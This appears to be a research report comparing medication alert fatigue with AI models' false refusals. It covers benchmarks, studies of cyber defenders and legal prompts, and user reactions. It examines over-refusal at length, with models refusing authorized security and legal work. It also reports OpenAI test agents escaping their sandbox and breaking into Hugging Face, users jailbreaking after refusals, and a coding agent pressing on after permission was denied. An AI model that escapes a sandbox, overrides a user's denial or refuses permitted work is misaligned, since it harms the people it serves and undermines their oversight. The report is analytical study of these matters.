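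Pharmacists can develop alert fatigue too when alerts are moved to them. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* cites a study of almost 2.4 million interaction alerts in which pharmacists accepted 4.9%. After the hospital turned some alerts off, the acceptance rate rose to 15.6%. Part of this increase probably came from removing alerts that pharmacists had always overridden, as at Johns Hopkins.

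According to *CDIX program makes alerts more meaningful*, the CDIX pharmacy software does not print the prescription label for a critical drug interaction until the pharmacist has consulted the prescriber. A guide suggests alternative drugs for the two to discuss. This is in effect a hard stop, but it always leads to a conversation with someone who can resolve it, whereas the clinicians in the Pennsylvania trial had to start that conversation themselves. The CDIX researchers also measured the share of people who received both interacting drugs, which is a more useful outcome than alert acceptance.

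*Implementing pharmacist-prescriber collaboration to improve evidence-based anticoagulant use* describes a planned randomized trial that could provide stronger evidence. When a patient has an unsafe prescription for a blood thinner, the researchers will show different prescribers different alerts, including some that encourage them to work with a specialist pharmacist. The system will also keep monitoring the patient after the first prescription, which an ordinary alert doesn't do.

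### Using the patient's own data

Many false alerts occur because the software doesn't use information already in the patient's record. At the teaching hospital where pharmacists reviewed overrides, false alerts arose partly because the software checked for interactions over too long a period and didn't take patients' ECGs into account, even for drugs that are dangerous mainly when the ECG is abnormal. One pair of blood thinners accounted for half of the alerts.

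Masud and colleagues examined allergy alerts at an Alabama hospital. In 70% of the alerts, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the warning. In 52%, the patient had received it after someone recorded the allergy, and in 56% the patient received it again later. Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts by presuming that these patients tolerate the drug.

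The lower figure is much easier to defend, because in the other 18% of alerts the patient had received the drug only before the allergy was recorded, and that dose may have caused the reaction. Software that treated any previous dose as proof of tolerance would remove some of the most important warnings.

Even a dose given after the entry doesn't prove that the patient tolerated the drug. Prescribers overrode nearly every alert, so they may have given the drug without thinking about the allergy, and Masud and colleagues did not check how the patients fared. A safer rule might require some evidence that no reaction followed. The study was also retrospective, and the hospital did not turn any alerts off. It therefore estimated how many alerts a rule could remove, but did not test how removing them would affect patients or change the way clinicians treat the remaining alerts.

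A pilot trial of alerts for two blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban, shows that more specific alerts are feasible. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes alerts that took account of the reason for treatment, the patient's kidney function and other drugs. Between August 2022 and April 2023, 16 of 243 alerts (6.6%) were false because of incomplete data. Other alerts may have been unhelpful for different reasons. Only one prescriber asked to leave the trial.

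Patient data can be used to decide whether to show an alert, or it can be displayed inside the alert. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* includes a six-month randomized trial of the second approach in primary care. Researchers added patients' laboratory results to interaction alerts, hoping doctors would pay more attention to them. Doctors were less likely to accept alerts that displayed potassium levels associated with hyperkalemia, a dangerous excess of potassium in the blood. The result is hard to explain, and it is a reason to test such changes even when their benefit seems obvious.

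### Maintaining alerts

An alert that works well at first can fail later because the drugs, the software or the hospital's policies have changed, so someone has to keep checking it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Mayo Clinic did this in the first half of 2023. The study excluded interaction and allergy alerts, but its method would work for those too.

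The clinic had about 1,500 different interruptive alerts, and 11 of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The researchers plotted how often each alert appeared over time and showed the results to a panel of more than 30 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and technical staff. The panel discussed why each alert was necessary and why people overrode it.

The largest source of overrides was a reminder to check which drugs a patient had been taking at home. Staff took no action on 299,523 of its 303,166 appearances. Pharmacists and doctors shared this task, and the alert appeared if a doctor opened the record before the pharmacist had finished. Another alert was supposed to prompt nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. It relied on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's long-term problem list instead of the reason for the current admission. It also gave nurses no button for arranging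 the assessment.

In both cases, the override rate reflected a design fault that the clinic could correct. But four of the eight alerts with the most overrides over the whole period existed to meet legal or accreditation requirements, so the clinic could not drop them even though clinicians saw them as interruptions and nobody found them useful.

Three other alerts had become much more frequent during the six months. One warned staff that an infected patient was not under the right isolation precautions. The clinic had designed it for infection control administrators and later changed it to interrupt nurses and doctors as well. Overrides rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site, but technical staff found no error in the alert's logic. Interviews with clinical staff and managers helped explain the rise. The clinic had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19, and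 the alert no longer suited the new policy.

Al Wahsh and colleagues developed a way to find faulty alerts but had no comparison group to test whether patients benefited. During the blood thinner pilot, the researchers also found and corrected two errors in its alerts, and they credit quality checks for this. Without such checks, researchers running a trial could wrongly conclude that a sound idea had failed.

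Other hospitals have set up permanent committees. At St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, a group drawn from several professions meets regularly to evaluate alerts, according to Medical Xpress' *Customized drug interaction alerts address alert fatigue, protect patients* (2019). Patient Safety Solutions' *How Are Alerts in Ambulatory CPOE Doing* (2021) suggests that such a committee should check each new alert after one, three and six months to see how often it appears, how often clinicians override it, whether it has achieved its purpose and whether it has caused unexpected problems. In the Pennsylvania trial, a committee that stopped checking after three months would have missed the decline in compliance.

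Many hospitals probably know little about how well their alerts work. For *A Tool for Evaluating Medication Alerting Systems*, researchers asked people who worked with these systems how effective their own hospital's alerts were. Of the 17 who answered, eight were negative, seven neutral and two positive, and none offered any evidence.

### Whether fewer overrides meant fewer injuries

Most of these changes aimed to reduce overrides, but accepting an alert is useful only if it helps the patient. In the Pennsylvania trial, some clinicians who followed the alert delayed treatment that their patients needed. A doctor who overrides an alert may also still carry out the recommended monitoring.

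Measured acceptance rates depend on the method researchers use. They can count how often clinicians click the button that cancels an order, or they can search the chart for any later change that follows the advice. Hussain and colleagues found three studies that did both. Acceptance was 26% by clicks and 41% by chart review in one study, 40% and 66% in another, and 18% and 47% in the third. Counting clicks misses corrections that clinicians make after closing the alert, while chart review includes corrections they would have made anyway. A hospital that switched from counting clicks to chart review could therefore report a large improvement without changing its alerts.

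*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies of alerts shown at the time of prescribing. The alerts improved prescribing in 58 of them (84%). Fifty of the 56 before-and-after studies (89%) reported a benefit, compared with eight of the 13 randomized trials (62%). Most of the before-and-after studies did not account for seasonal changes, and only two of the randomized trials clearly concealed which group the next participant would join. The difference in results could be due to chance or to different kinds of alert, but it suggests that uncontrolled studies make alerts look better than they are.

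The kind of alert also seemed to matter. Alerts that combined a drug order with a laboratory result improved prescribing in 9 of 11 studies, compared with 5 of 10 for interaction alerts. This is consistent with the case for using patient data, although a count of studies doesn't account for their size or reliability. All four studies of passive alerts reported a benefit, but none was randomized.

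Only 11 of the 69 studies reported patient outcomes. Seven found a benefit, including fewer falls, less kidney damage and fewer serious adverse drug events. Two found no significant effect. Another, the Pennsylvania trial, reported treatment delays. In the eleventh, surgical site infections rose after the hospital introduced its alerts, though the researchers considered the rate acceptable. Two of the seven favorable studies were randomized trials. One found a lower risk of injury. The other, led by Bakker, found that interaction alerts reduced the prescribing of high-risk drug combinations and shortened stays in intensive care. Bakker's trial is among the best evidence that interaction alerts can help patients, because it was also one of the two trials that properly concealed the assignment.

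Studies of alert redesign provide much less evidence about injuries. Paterno and colleagues measured compliance. The Johns Hopkins researchers measured acceptance and acknowledged that adverse drug events would have been a more important outcome. Hussain and colleagues compared acceptance rates and noted that few studies report both acceptance and patient outcomes. These studies can't show whether tiers, fewer alerts or pharmacist review prevented any harm.

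AHRQ's review, *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, covers 33 articles published between 2015 and April 2023, most of them systematic reviews. The reviewers found moderate-strength evidence that ordering systems with medication alerts reduce medication errors, but only low-strength evidence that they prevent adverse drug events. They rated the evidence for improved or targeted alerts as moderate for both outcomes. This is the strongest support for redesigning alerts, but the category combines many kinds of changes, and the rating doesn't show which of them work.

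The benefits may also depend on who builds the system. The AHRQ review points out that much of the early evidence came from hospitals whose own experts designed the software, tested it and adapted it to local patients. One early study found a 55% reduction in medication errors that nobody caught in time. Most US hospitals now buy their alerts from companies and can adapt them less, so they can't assume they will get the same results.

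The AHRQ reviewers could not estimate the net benefit of alerts because researchers usually measured benefits and harms in different studies and settings. They recommend measuring both in the same study. For the warfarin alert, researchers would have had to count the patients in both groups who bled as well as those whose treatment was late.

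## Which legitimate requests models refuse, and how users respond

Hospitals keep the orders and charts that reviewers need to judge whether an override was right. Researchers outside AI companies rarely have comparable records of refusals. Most instead send models harmless requests that look harmful and count how many the models refuse.

### How researchers measure false refusals

Many test prompts use a word that has both a violent and a harmless meaning. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a small model that refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. XSTest, a widely used test set from 2023, has 250 safe prompts written by hand. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts that an automated process rewrote to seem toxic while remaining harmless. OR-Bench-Hard is a smaller set of especially difficult prompts.

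Searching replies for stock phrases is an easy way to detect refusals, but it can overcount or undercount them. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, compared a phrase search with the verdicts of two AI models acting as judges. GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% by the search but 20.9% by the judges, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. Claude Opus 5 words its refusals more conversationally, and its rate was 7.0% by the search and 11.5% by the judges.

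Judges make mistakes, so Jordan counted a refusal only if both judges agreed, and then labeled 100 replies by hand, mostly difficult ones. The hand labels matched 91% of the verdicts on which the judges agreed. In seven of the eight mismatches, the judges labeled the reply a refusal and Jordan labeled it an answer, so the measured refusal rates may be slightly too high.

The rates also depend on the criteria, as they do for overrides. Kim and Kim count partial and overly cautious answers as false refusals, while Jordan puts partial answers in a separate category. The people who build a test set also have to decide which prompts are benign. PHTest, for example, separates 1,149 controversial prompts from its benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 20.1% of the controversial prompts and 5.7% of the benign ones, so its apparent rate of false refusals depends heavily on whether the controversial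 prompts are counted as benign.

### Old tests and hidden blocks

In August 2026, Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to two models each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5), OpenAI (GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-5 mini) and Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash). The table shows results for five of the sets. It lists classifier blocks only for Opus 5, the one model with a substantial number of them.

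| Test set | Prompts | Opus 5: blocked by the filter | Opus 5: refused by the model | Other five models: refused by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (benign) | 250 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% to 2.8% |
| OKTest (benign) | 300 | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% to 1.7% |
| OR-Bench-Hard (benign) | 1,319 | 17.4% | 6.2% | 7.0% to 32.8% |
| FalseReject (benign) | 1,187 | 13.0% | 15.7% | 15.2% to 45.2% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 191 | 34.6% | 59.7% | 71.2% to 98.4% |

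On XSTest, each model refused between one and seven of the 250 prompts. These differences are too small to show much about which model is more restrictive. Refusals may be this rare because models have become better at understanding such prompts, or because developers trained them on the test itself, which has been public for three years. On FalseReject, a newer set, refusal rates still differ clearly between models.

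The older test sets are still useful for small models, which organizations can run on their own machines. Kim and Kim trained four small models on examples of how to respond to harmful requests. When each example opened with a stock refusal, their version of Llama 3.1 8B answered only 39% of XSTest's safe prompts. When the examples kept the explanation of the danger but dropped the stock refusal, it answered 71%. This second version still complied with only 2% of the harmful requests in one test, but its compliance in another rose from 2% to 6%. These were experimental versions, so the rates don't apply to the released models, but the results suggest that stock phrases in training examples teach models to react to alarming words.

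Single prompts may also be easier for models to handle than real work. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) built a test from longer conversations and found that false refusals were especially common in complex ones.

A test that examines only the model's responses can miss many refusals. On OR-Bench-Hard, Opus 5 refused 6.2% of the prompts, the lowest rate of the six models, but Anthropic's filter blocked another 17.4%, for a total of 23.6%. GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have lower totals even if every block Jordan recorded for them had occurred on this set. Across all ten sets, the filter accounted for about half of Opus 5's refusals, blocking 794 prompts while the model refused 790.

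Of the 794 blocked prompts, 517, or about two thirds, were labeled benign in the test sets. The share of wrong blocks may differ in ordinary use, because the test sets had about ten benign prompts for each harmful one, and the benign prompts were chosen to look dangerous. In real traffic, harmful requests are much rarer, but so are harmless requests that resemble them.

The filter blocked 17.4% of the benign prompts in OR-Bench-Hard and 16.3% of the harmful prompts in StrongREJECT. It probably targets particular dangers, such as cyberattacks, and leaves other harmful requests to the model, which itself refused 80.8% of the StrongREJECT prompts. Someone whose work involves one of those dangers could therefore encounter far more blocks than the averages suggest.

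### Requests from cyber defenders

Most prompts in these sets are artificial, but *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. The organizers had authorized this work, so the researchers treated every refusal as a mistake.

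Of the three models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. Overall, the models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. The refusal rate was highest for system hardening (closing off ways to attack a system), at 43.8%. It was 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment, 18.9% for incident response and zero for log analysis.

Campbell and colleagues searched the responses for typical phrases and counted outright refusals, deflections such as advice to consult a professional, and generic guidance without usable detail. A student who got a vague answer may have been just as stuck as one who was refused, but the share of requests that the models declined outright must be lower than 12.2%.

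Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained a word such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of other requests. The students wrote each request for whatever task they faced, so the requests with these words may also have concerned more sensitive tasks, although the researchers describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning. The reported rates imply that only about 120 requests contained such a word and that these account for about 36 of the 291 refusals, so the words on the researchers' list can't explain most of the refusals.

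Campbell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training programs to predict refusals. Given one refused and one answered request, a program that used only alarming words and claims of authorization picked out the refused one 57% of the time, barely better than chance. A program that used a numerical representation of the whole request did so 83% of the time. The models seem to have refused requests that resembled harmful ones in meaning. Defenders can hardly avoid that resemblance, because they have to discuss the same techniques as attackers.

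All three models date from 2024, so the study doesn't show how current models would do. The result for log analysis probably no longer holds, at least for models with strict filters like the ones that blocked Hugging Face.

### Claims of authority

Explaining that the work is allowed is a natural response to a refusal, but it seems to have backfired in the competition. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorization, such as those saying the user was on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the rest.

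Students may have mentioned their authorization mainly when they expected a refusal, which would produce a gap even if the claim had no effect. The researchers therefore reworded refused requests to leave out the claim, and the refusal rate for this group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This suggests that the claim itself mattered, although the models might have answered some of these requests on a second try without any change. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, was for requests with both an alarming word and a claim of authorization, but the other figures imply that there were only about ten such requests, too few for a reliable estimate.

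*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in legal work, with a cleaner comparison. The researchers tested four small open-weight models that a court or law firm could run itself to keep case files confidential. They gave each model 1,000 benign OR-Bench prompts on subjects that come up in criminal cases, such as violence and illegal acts. They sent every prompt on its own, and again with an opening statement that the user was a defense lawyer or legal counsel at a national supreme court. They also tried a jailbreak, which is text meant to make a model ignore its restrictions.

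Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Apertus 8B refused significantly more often when the user claimed a legal role. The supreme court role generally had a larger effect than the lawyer role. Gemma and Apertus refused more often after a claim of legal authority than after the jailbreak text. Qwen 3 8B was the exception. It refused 21 of the 1,000 prompts without a role and about as few with one.

The researchers then asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real criminal judgments by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Each cell in the table shows the refusal rate without a role, then with the supreme court role. The OR-Bench columns are averages over the five subjects.

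| Model | OR-Bench, French | OR-Bench, German | Judgments, English | Judgments, French | Judgments, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8%, 46.4% | 16.4%, 52.4% | 18.8%, 69.0% | 12.5%, 23.4% | 25.6%, 28.5% |
| Apertus 8B | 1.6%, 25.0% | 2.0%, 3.8% | 1.4%, 3.9% | 1.1%, 19.3% | 0.8%, 2.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.4%, 12.6% | 4.4%, 7.6% | 0.5%, 0.1% | 0.4%, 0.1% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0%, 0.4% | 0%, 0.6% | 0.2%, 0.2% | 0%, 0.1% | 0.1%, 0.4% |

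A law firm that uses Llama 3.1 in English could get more than three times as many refusals if it follows the common advice to tell the model who is asking. It could avoid nearly all refusals by switching to Gemma or Qwen, which processed almost every paragraph whether or not the user claimed a role. Running a model on one's own machines therefore doesn't by itself end refusals.

Neither team tested a current frontier model, so it's unclear whether the strongest models still react this way. One recent model, Gemma 4, released in 2026, showed the effect, but only on the artificial prompts.

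Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate claims of authority with jailbreak attempts, which often include false ones, or that a justification marks the request as sensitive. Some distrust is reasonable because anyone can claim authority, so the claim is only weak evidence that a request is legitimate. But if honest users also make such claims, they are weak evidence of bad intent too, and a model that refuses more often because of them penalizes people for explaining themselves. Verified access avoids this problem by checking the user outside the conversation.

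OpenAI's advice to state a clear defensive purpose may still be sound, because explaining a task's purpose is different from claiming permission to do it. The risk is greater for companies that run automated security agents, whose standing instructions probably say the agent is authorized to analyze threats. Campbell and colleagues warn that such a statement could raise the refusal rate. A company can easily check this by running the same tasks with and without the statement.

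There is much less evidence for other sensitive fields. Kucherenko and colleagues expect similar problems in medicine, military work and human rights reviews, but tested none of them. For biology, Anthropic's billing rule for blocked requests suggests few false positives but gives no rate.

### How people rate refusals

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, enter a prompt, compare two models' responses, and vote for one or declare a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) used a program trained to recognize refusals to analyze 49,938 of these comparisons. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time. Refusals won 16% of the time if the model cited a technical limit, such as a lack of current data, and 8% if it cited ethical concerns. Ethical refusals won 4% of the time when compared with ordinary answers.

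Voters were less harsh toward longer ethical refusals, perhaps because these were more likely to include an explanation or an alternative. Ethical refusals also won slightly more often when OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt as potentially harmful (11% of the time, compared with 7% when it had not). The tool had not flagged 70% of the prompts that led to ethical refusals, including requests for jokes and for ways to cheat in video games. Some of those refusals may still have been right, since an automated tool can miss harmful requests.

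These votes show what visitors wanted. They are a poor guide to what a model should refuse, because someone who asks for help with a crime will also prefer the model that provides it.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from the same site, now called LMArena, to estimate how refusals affect competition between models. They found that proprietary models gave better answers than open-source ones but refused more often, which let weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. The researchers estimate that proprietary models could gain market share if every model had to follow the same moderation policy. The result suggests that refusals push some demand toward less restrictive models, but it comes from a statistical model of votes, and a company that has already paid for one provider's software can't switch as easily as a site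 visitor can vote for a different model.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined how best to refuse. In the study, 480 people imagined having a particular good or bad reason for a request, then rated a response written in advance. Each response was a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a refusal with a suggestion of something related, partial help or a full answer. Participants rated full answers highest, even when they were imagining bad intentions, and flat refusals lowest. Partial help reduced ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the system again by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Refusals with an explanation or suggestion fell in between.

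Zheng and colleagues defined partial help in this experiment as a deliberately vague or incomplete response that appears cooperative and doesn't mention a refusal. A participant who only rates the response isn't harmed by it, but a security analyst could mistake a vague account of some malware for a complete one and leave a system exposed. A flat refusal at least shows that the work remains undone. Employers would also find it harder to count refusals that look like ordinary answers. Partial help that states clearly what it leaves out would be safer for professional work, but the experiment didn't test it.

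Models can often give honest partial help. Jordan took 265 requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, that models had sometimes refused. None came from the sets of clearly harmful prompts. Jordan had each one rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same subject, and models consistently answered 263 of the rewritten requests. When models refuse, they could therefore often offer to explain the subject. This would help an analyst who needs to understand an attack more than one who needs a working script to stop it.

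### What people do after a refusal

Unlike ratings, conversation logs show what people did. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, examined two public collections of conversations with models released between 2023 and 2025. People who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the model does, so comparing all refused users with everyone else would be misleading. Kireyev instead used the randomness in models' responses, which can lead the same model to refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. If the users who were refused leave more often than those who got an answer, the refusal is the likely reason.

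The adjustment changed the estimates for some models substantially. For Koala, an early open model, the simple comparison suggested that a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 21 percentage points. The adjusted estimate was three points, too small to distinguish from zero.

Kireyev obtained fairly precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven, refusals reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The reduction was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, at 17 points, and fell to 13 and then 10 points for two later versions. GPT-4.1 mini, the newest model, showed almost no effect. But its 20,690 conversations came from just 1,017 users, about 20 each, so this result may reflect how frequent users behave more than how people respond to newer models.

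A user who stops writing may have given up, started a new conversation or gone to a competitor. Neither the logs nor a provider's own records show which of these happened.

They contain more information about the users who continued the conversation after a refusal. Among follow-up messages that contained any text, 58% repeated or reworded the refused request. Another 20% tried a jailbreak, such as role play or threats, compared with 6.5% of follow-ups after an ordinary answer. The increase in jailbreaks is stronger evidence of how users react to refusals, because people often refine a request after getting an answer too. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41% of follow-ups after a refusal were empty messages, which made the model respond again. Kireyev checked some of these conversations and found that the model had often then produced what it had just refused.

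Resending a refused prompt unchanged probably works less often now. Jordan sent refused prompts from the benign and controversial sets to the same models four more times. Depending on the model, between 2% and 15% of the prompts were sometimes refused and sometimes answered, though these shares would be higher under looser rules for counting refusals.

None of this shows how employees react when a model refuses approved work. The people in these logs were using free research sites, and Kireyev selected requests that an automated tool had rated at least slightly risky, so many of the refusals may have been correct. An employee with a deadline has a stronger reason to persist than a curious visitor, but may also have more to lose from attempting a jailbreak on a company account, and may have access to other models.

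An employer that waits for complaints will probably hear little about refusals. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in one of the two collections that Kireyev later used and less than 1% in the other, and that users gave feedback mostly about poor answers. Kireyev found that complaints were eight times as common after a refusal as after an answer, but answers are so much more common than refusals that they can still attract most of the complaints.

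### Permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent, a program that edits files and runs commands for a programmer, may ask for permission before it acts. This safeguard works much like a medication alert, because the programmer can approve the action and carry on, as a prescriber can with a soft stop.

Some programmers stop reading these prompts or turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents and lists the user's review of the agent's actions as a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information, such as when it showed a command to run a script but not what the script would do. Some reports involved both. Such reports can't show how often automatic approval causes no trouble.

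Companies have responded by making their agents ask permission less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that its agent, Claude Code, produces 84% fewer prompts when it runs in a sandbox, an isolated area where it can act without asking. This figure doesn't measure how often users approved the remaining prompts or how carefully they read them. After Johns Hopkins removed about three quarters of its interaction alerts, clinicians did not accept other kinds of alerts more often. Programmers might likewise keep approving prompts out of habit, at least for a while.

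Claude Code also has an auto mode, in which an AI model decides whether to approve each action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) warns that users may have little or no control over such automated reviewers. Another mode runs actions without any review.

A high approval rate would be as hard to interpret as a high override rate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that people may repeatedly approve actions out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, and not because they trust the agent more. A company that took frequent approvals to mean that users want fewer checks could loosen its safeguards for the wrong reason. It would have to review a sample of the approved actions, much as hospitals review charts, to find out whether the approvals were justified.

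Denying permission doesn't always stop the agent either. One practitioner in the study denied several of its requests, and the agent continued with a different approach. The practitioner could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit they had tried to set.

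## How organizations get around refusals, from incident reports, interviews and surveys

Chat logs from public websites show how visitors react to a refusal. The evidence about organizations consists of a few incident reports, complaints from people who do security work, and surveys of employees who use AI without permission. The most detailed case is the break-in at Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets.

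### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents in a sandbox without open internet access. It had turned off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber work, so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents found a flaw in the service that supplied their software packages and used it to reach the internet from July 8. They inferred that Hugging Face might host material relevant to their test problems. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems using login credentials that some of its users had left exposed online.

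Hugging Face detected the intrusion with an AI system that sorts through security signals. The company closed the flaw and removed the intruders, then disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side on July 19 and told Hugging Face the next day.

Hugging Face's security team needed to know what the agents had done, which credentials they had touched and which of their actions were decoys. The log held more than 17,000 events, so the team used AI models to analyze it, starting with commercial ones. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code.

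The company's first statement did not name the models. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, based on a longer report that Hugging Face published on July 27. The models "refused a large part of that work", which implies that they did some of it. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, adds that the safeguards treated taking an exploit apart the same as launching one. None of these accounts gives the number of refused requests or shows how many refusals came from the models rather than from separate filters.

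The team then moved the work to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. According to noze, the team used a compressed version of the model to decode the attackers' hidden messages and to build a tool for examining the log. Hugging Face reports that its AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Because the team ran the model on Hugging Face's machines, neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials left the company's systems.

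Hugging Face advised other defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready to run before an incident. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was sending feedback to the providers. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, went further in a post quoted in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), writing that all defenders need more powerful models "without restrictions".

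Forlini (2026) points out in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that Hugging Face's business depends on open models and that Delangue has opposed policies that would restrict them. The company therefore benefits if others decide they need an open model too. OpenAI's report confirms the intrusion, but the account of the refusals comes only from Hugging Face.

The Hugging Face case is good evidence that safeguards can block authorized work when an organization badly needs it. It is weaker evidence that the refusals did any damage, because the company still finished the analysis quickly and doesn't report that the refusals gave the intruders more time.

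The case is also weak evidence on whether safeguards stop real attackers. Hugging Face complained that the intruder was bound by no usage policy while its own investigators were blocked. This was true of the intruder, but only because it came from a test in which OpenAI had deliberately removed the safeguards. A criminal would have to get past safeguards or find a capable model without them.

On July 21, OpenAI announced that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access program, which gave the company looser filters after Anthropic's models had refused the work. OpenAI's own agents had caused the break-in and the case was in the news, so an ordinary applicant can't count on similar treatment.

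Outside experts drew different lessons from the case. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting researcher at King's College London, told AsiaOne that safeguards put defenders at a disadvantage if attackers can still get capable models. Shrenik Kothari, a financial analyst, thought providers should keep their safeguards but decide more carefully who gets which capabilities. According to the article, providers hesitate to loosen their filters because attackers in recent breaches had passed off their requests to models as legitimate defense work.

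### Refusals during routine maintenance

Refusals can also interrupt routine security work. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, describes one case in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026). He had just released an open-source AI agent called OpenWorker, and his team wanted to check its code for weaknesses. They tried two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code with Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex mapped out possible attacks on the program but refused to go beyond a certain point. Claude Code tried to continue with a less capable model, which is how Anthropic's fallback for Fable works. The team completed the review with two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

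Ng sees no security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code, but a model can't verify who owns the code. OpenWorker's code is public, so an attacker targeting its users could submit the same files with the same request.

Ng campaigns for open-weight models, and his article also promotes OpenWorker. He writes that the review gave his team confidence in the program's security, but he doesn't report what it found. Readers therefore can't tell whether GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did the job as well as the refusing models would have.

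techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is about a much smaller task. The blogger, a senior product engineer, asked Claude Code for easy ways to improve the security of a product. It found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped it. The engineer knew about Anthropic's verified access program but objected to its conditions. Applicants wait several business days and show identity documents, and they give up any exemption from Anthropic's usual data retention. They may still be turned down.

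For a one-line fix, applying would take far longer than writing the line by hand. Applying makes more sense for recurring work, and this engineer had run into the problem before. They had wanted to know whether published attack code would work against their own services, and complained that Claude declined and sent them to an older model that was also restrictive.

### Who decides, and who can still see the work

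Hugging Face and Ng's team both turned to other models, but organizations can get around a refusal in several other ways. These methods differ in who makes the decision and who can see what happens next.

| Route | Who decides | Who can see the second attempt | Documented use after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the request | The employee | The same provider, and the employer if it keeps the conversations | Common in public chat logs, but little evidence from workplaces |
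| Personal account | The employee | The provider of that account | No clear case; surveys cover unapproved use in general |
| Another approved provider | The employee or team | The second provider and the employer | Ng's team tried two providers, and both refused |
| Automatic rerouting by a company gateway | The company, in advance | The company, and anyone who hosts the second model | A proposal only |
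| Self-hosted model | The company | The company | Hugging Face's log analysis |
| Change of supplier or contract terms | Management | The new supplier, or the old one under new terms | Hugging Face's entry into OpenAI's program |

The last column contains little information. Most documented cases concern cybersecurity, and only Hugging Face and Ng describe every step from the refused request to the finished work.

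### Routes open to an employee

Rewording a refused request is the workaround with the fewest drawbacks. The employee keeps the same model and data protection, and the provider can see both versions of the request. But the provider may be unable to tell whether the new version is a clarification or a jailbreak, and even experts can disagree.

In June 2026, after reports of a jailbreak in Fable's safeguards for cyber tasks, the US government used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, days after their release. A group of security leaders headed by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, asked the government to lift the controls. SC Media reports that they argued the jailbreak had only enabled secure code review, which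 finds flaws in software so that its owners can fix them.

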